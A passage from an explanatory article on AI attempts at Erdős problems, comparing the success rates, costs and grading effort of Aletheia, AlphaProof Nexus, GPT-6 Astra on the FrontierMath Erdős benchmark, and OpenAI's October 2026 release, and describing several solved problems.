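The shares of the 700 are probably a little low. Nobody graded the 488 answers that the checker rejected, and some of them may have been correct. Most of the first graders were not specialists in the relevant areas, and they worked fast to narrow the answers to 27 candidates for the experts. Feng and colleagues also did not give Aletheia the definitions that Bloom lays out on the site, so it often used a different, equally valid meaning of a technical term. With those definitions, it might have solved some of the 50 problems it misread, but the intended versions were usually harder.

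The list had also lost some of its easiest entries by then. In October, Sawhney and Sellke had found published solutions to ten of the roughly 640 problems listed as unresolved at the time. They looked only for old papers, and their success rate of about 1.6% was close to Aletheia's 1.9%.

Feng and colleagues point out that people who argue that AI is "accelerating science" tend to present cases where it finished a task faster than a person would have, but seldom subtract the hours that experts spend on wrong answers, subtle errors and searches for uncredited sources. In this project, people graded about 15 answers for every useful one, and 50 for every one that seemed new.

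### A public record of attempts

Paata Ivanisvili, a mathematician, and Mehmet Mars Seven set up a website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, to record attempts whether or not they worked. Most of the early attempts used GPT-5.2 Pro. In January 2026 The Decoder reported Tao's warning that negative results rarely get published while positive ones go viral. It also reported that the success rate on the tracker was one to two percent, with the successes concentrated among the easier problems.

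On the tracker, "solved" means only that a model claimed a solution. Reviewers add a separate label. "Accepted" means somebody has verified the answer and can cite a source for the verification, "known" that it reproduces an existing result, and "technicality" that it fits the wording but misses the intended problem. Many attempts can remain unreviewed, and it isn't obvious whether to exclude them or count them as failures. Since the site accepts only attempts by the most advanced models, the success rate for everything people tried that winter was probably lower.

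Even so, one to two percent agrees well with Aletheia's 13 out of 700. At that rate, a list of 700 problems would yield between seven and 14 solutions. One pass over the open problems with that winter's models would therefore have produced far fewer than 100 solutions, even counting those found in the literature.

### AlphaProof Nexus

In May 2026 DeepMind reported that AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%. Lean checked the proofs, so nobody had to read hundreds of plausible but wrong ones. But the 353 were Lean statements, and the nine successes belonged to seven problems, as the section on partial results explained. Adamczewski and Bloom counted only four of the seven (26, 125, 152 and 846) as unambiguously settled.

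So dividing four by 353 would not give a success rate per problem. Volunteers also chose which problems to formalize, and problems that are easy to state in Lean may not be typical of the whole list.

DeepMind's announcement, which Quanta Magazine quotes, put the "per-problem cost" at "a few hundred dollars", which could mean the cost of each attempt or of each success. If it means each attempt, then at $300, for example, the whole run cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each statement resolved. If it means each success, the figure leaves out the cost of the failed attempts.

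### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom built their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, to avoid these problems. They fixed the list of questions in advance, gave every model the same tools and budget, and reported every result. Bloom chose only questions whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

There are 68 conjectures, covering 65 numbered problems. One problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always differ. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each value has its own conjecture, so this problem accounts for three of the 68. A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove it in Lean. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

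At the launch on 1 September 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. The two older OpenAI models in the test, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none, as did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

Astra's two successes were problems 74 and 126. Problem 126 is about how many primes must divide at least one sum of two numbers chosen from n different whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in their first joint paper that the number of primes is at least a constant multiple of log n. Erdős later asked for any bound that grows faster, and Astra proved one that grows like √n.

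Astra also disproved Problem 1, but this isn't counted in the score because the solution went over the cost limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testers first used the rates of an older model, which were about half as high. When they recalculated, the solution had cost $405. Erdős called Problem 1 "perhaps my first serious problem", and it dates from 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property. So does the set 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest member must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best earlier sets, it was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra showed that the answer is no, because for large enough n the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes.

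Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. It solved three more problems (1, 548 and 571), bringing its total to five of the 68. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution, compared with around $10,000 per solution in the benchmark run alone.

The extra runs also show that a single percentage can mislead, because success varied so much between problems. Astra solved Problem 74 in all six of its attempts and Problem 126 in all four. It solved Problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures and solved none of them. Repeating an attempt helps with a problem that the model can sometimes solve, but for most of these problems there was no sign that it could.

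Writing a proof in Lean is hard in itself, so the scores may understate what the models can do. Epoch AI gives the unit distance problem as an example. Its original proof was 18 pages long, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

Aletheia's 1.9% and Astra's 3% don't show how much AI improved in the nine months between them, because they cover different sets of problems. Aletheia's figure covers every open problem on the site, including obscure ones and ones with answers already in print, while Astra's covers Bloom's selection of the hardest. By 29 October, 17 of those 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI. That count includes solutions from anybody by any method and leaves out failed attempts, so it isn't a success rate. It is still striking, because Bloom estimated in August that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by then.

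### OpenAI's October release

Many of the 17 came from the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released in October. This time the company also published statistics on how many problems the model tried, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which also says that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech and colleagues put the number of problems tried at about 4,000, from all over mathematics, of which 372 led to a claimed result.

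The 372 are 9.3% of the 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of them as fully solved, so the rate for complete solutions is about 6%. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics. These rates are not comparable with the ones above, because Erdős problems were only a small part of the 4,000. But solving 6% of a list of major open problems is a far greater achievement than Aletheia's 6.5% of answers that had already passed a check.

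### Obscure problems and famous ones

Adamczewski and Bloom remarked that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure, which fits the results from before Howlett's article well. Solutions to harder problems came later. Problem 1196 is about primitive sets, in which no number divides any other, such as 2, 5, 9 and 21. Quanta Magazine describes its solution as one of Barreto and Price's more significant results. It was a step up from Problem 728, although Bloom does not put it in the top group.

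He does put three others there, problems 90, 146 and 183. Problem 90 is the unit distance problem. Problem 146 is about how many lines a network can have without containing a given smaller network, and 183 is about colouring the lines of a network with many colours while avoiding a triangle in a single colour. All three were famous in their fields, and mathematicians had written many papers on them and proved partial results. Bloom calls the solution of these problems by AI a "watershed moment".

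For the unit distance problem, Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. In a grid with spacing 1, a point away from the edge has four others at distance 1. If the spacing shrinks to 1/5, such a point has 12, because 3² + 4² = 5² allows eight slanting steps of length 1 as well as the four straight ones. Larger grids allow finer spacings with more of these steps, so the number of unit distances grows slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős expected that no arrangement could do much better, and most mathematicians agreed.

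OpenAI's model found a construction that does. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, it starts with a grid in a higher-dimensional space, chosen for symmetries that put many more pairs of points at the same distance, and then flattens the grid onto the plane. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Will Sawin soon improved the construction. Within weeks, four mathematicians, including Bloom, had used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. None of the AI results from before February had consequences like these.

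Fame is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because it reflects how much effort people have spent on a problem, not how complicated the answer is. Problem 548, which dates from 1962, is whether a network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines must contain every tree with k points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. The threshold can't be lower, because a network made of separate clusters of k − 1 points, with every pair in a cluster joined, has exactly (k − 2)n/2 lines, and each cluster has too few points to contain the tree.

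Astra's proof that the answer is yes is surprisingly short. It considers every possible order of the points and averages the number of lines from the first point to later ones. For a network with n points and m lines, this average is 2m/n. Induction shows that if the network doesn't contain the tree, the average is at most k − 2, so m is at most (k − 2)n/2. Specialists had missed this proof for over 60 years, and Astra found it in only one of three attempts.

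The unit distance result overtook Howlett's February judgement that AI was nowhere near solving major open problems. Solutions to problems 146 and 183 and to the oldest Erdős problem followed. Outside the database, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 while working with the company's internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.
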